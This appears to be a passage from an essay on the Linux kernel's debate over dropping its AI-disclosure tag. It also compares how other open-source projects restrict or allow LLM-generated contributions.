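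Linux Stans reports that some contributors had never heard of the tag, while others left it out because they feared a backlash. Jonathan Corbet told the meeting that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it. Torvalds worried that a compulsory tag might scare people away from AI tools. The developers still wanted to know how contributors had made their patches, and suggested that contributors explain this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches.

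Pinchart objected on the mailing list that the project still needed to set expectations about AI, even if some people ignored them. Torvalds answered with sarcasm about banning compilers. Linuxiac reported on 16 October that several prominent maintainers backed the patch to remove the AI tag requirement, but nobody had merged it yet. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, thought the removal was certain to go ahead.

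*Corporate Linux* complains that if the kernel gets worse, it will be hard to tell whether LLM-generated code was to blame. That worry is fair, but a tag on a tenth of the changes wasn't much use for this either. The essay also predicts that companies will be able to escape the GPL because nobody will know which parts a human wrote, but they would still have to replace decades of human-written code.

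The essay is more convincing about who can take part. It quotes LWN's account of Torvalds describing an AI clean-up of his own code that takes hours and that a free LLM account couldn't handle. When asked whether this might shut out bright newcomers, he said the project wanted only serious developers, including ones with enough resources. He also thought it was time to make contributing harder for new people. That might relieve Stoakes, but the remark about resources fits badly with "We're not forcing anybody to use it". A newcomer without an AI budget could reasonably take that remark as a warning, even though it isn't a rule.

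### Projects with stricter rules

According to Slashdot, System76's ban covers AI-generated content in its COSMIC desktop. It might not stop an engineer there from using an LLM to look for bugs in a colleague's code.

Other projects have drawn the line in different places:

- elementary OS refuses AI-generated code and design work, and Gentoo had also banned AI by February, according to Marques da Costa (2026), in *Re: GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions*.
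- Redox OS, which has its own kernel, prohibits contributions generated by LLMs, as Help Desk Geek reports.
- AerynOS bans LLM-generated content but lets people translate their issues and comments into English with an LLM, according to Linuxiac's *AerynOS Blocks LLM Use, Citing Ethical Training Data and Environmental Costs*.
- GNOME rejects desktop extensions that show signs of AI generation, such as calls to functions that don't exist, but allows authors to use AI for learning or fixing problems. Linux Magazine's *Gnome Says No to AI-Generated Extensions* describes the rule.

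Redox is the most relevant of these to a kernel developer who wants to leave, because it offers similar work without LLM-generated contributions. But it supports far less hardware than Linux, so few employers could switch to it along with the developer.

The game engine Bevy has a gentler policy that Linux could copy without giving up any tools. It says that people who reject AI should remain a valued part of the community, and it lets reviewers close contributions whose authors don't understand them. Torvalds agrees that contributors must understand their code. He could also have said that objectors remain valued, instead of suggesting that they walk away.

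These rules mostly apply to what contributors submit, so they affect AI review only when somebody posts the results. A free-software developer gave the example of an AI-written report that clearly identifies a memory leak. Pasting it into an issue would break a ban on all AI-generated content. But someone could reword every sentence and claim to have written it, or just read the report and fix the leak, and the project would probably never know. A total ban would keep Sashiko's emails off a mailing list but couldn't stop developers from using its findings.

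Fedora, a Linux distribution, drafted a policy that allows AI with disclosure but limits the use of AI tools to review contributions, according to a summary in *A policy on generative AI assisted contributions*, a discussion among scientific Python developers. GamingOnLinux's *Fedora Linux project agrees to allow AI assisted contributions* (2025) reports that the Fedora Council approved a final version in October 2025. The draft is closer to what Pinchart asked for in July than any of the bans are.
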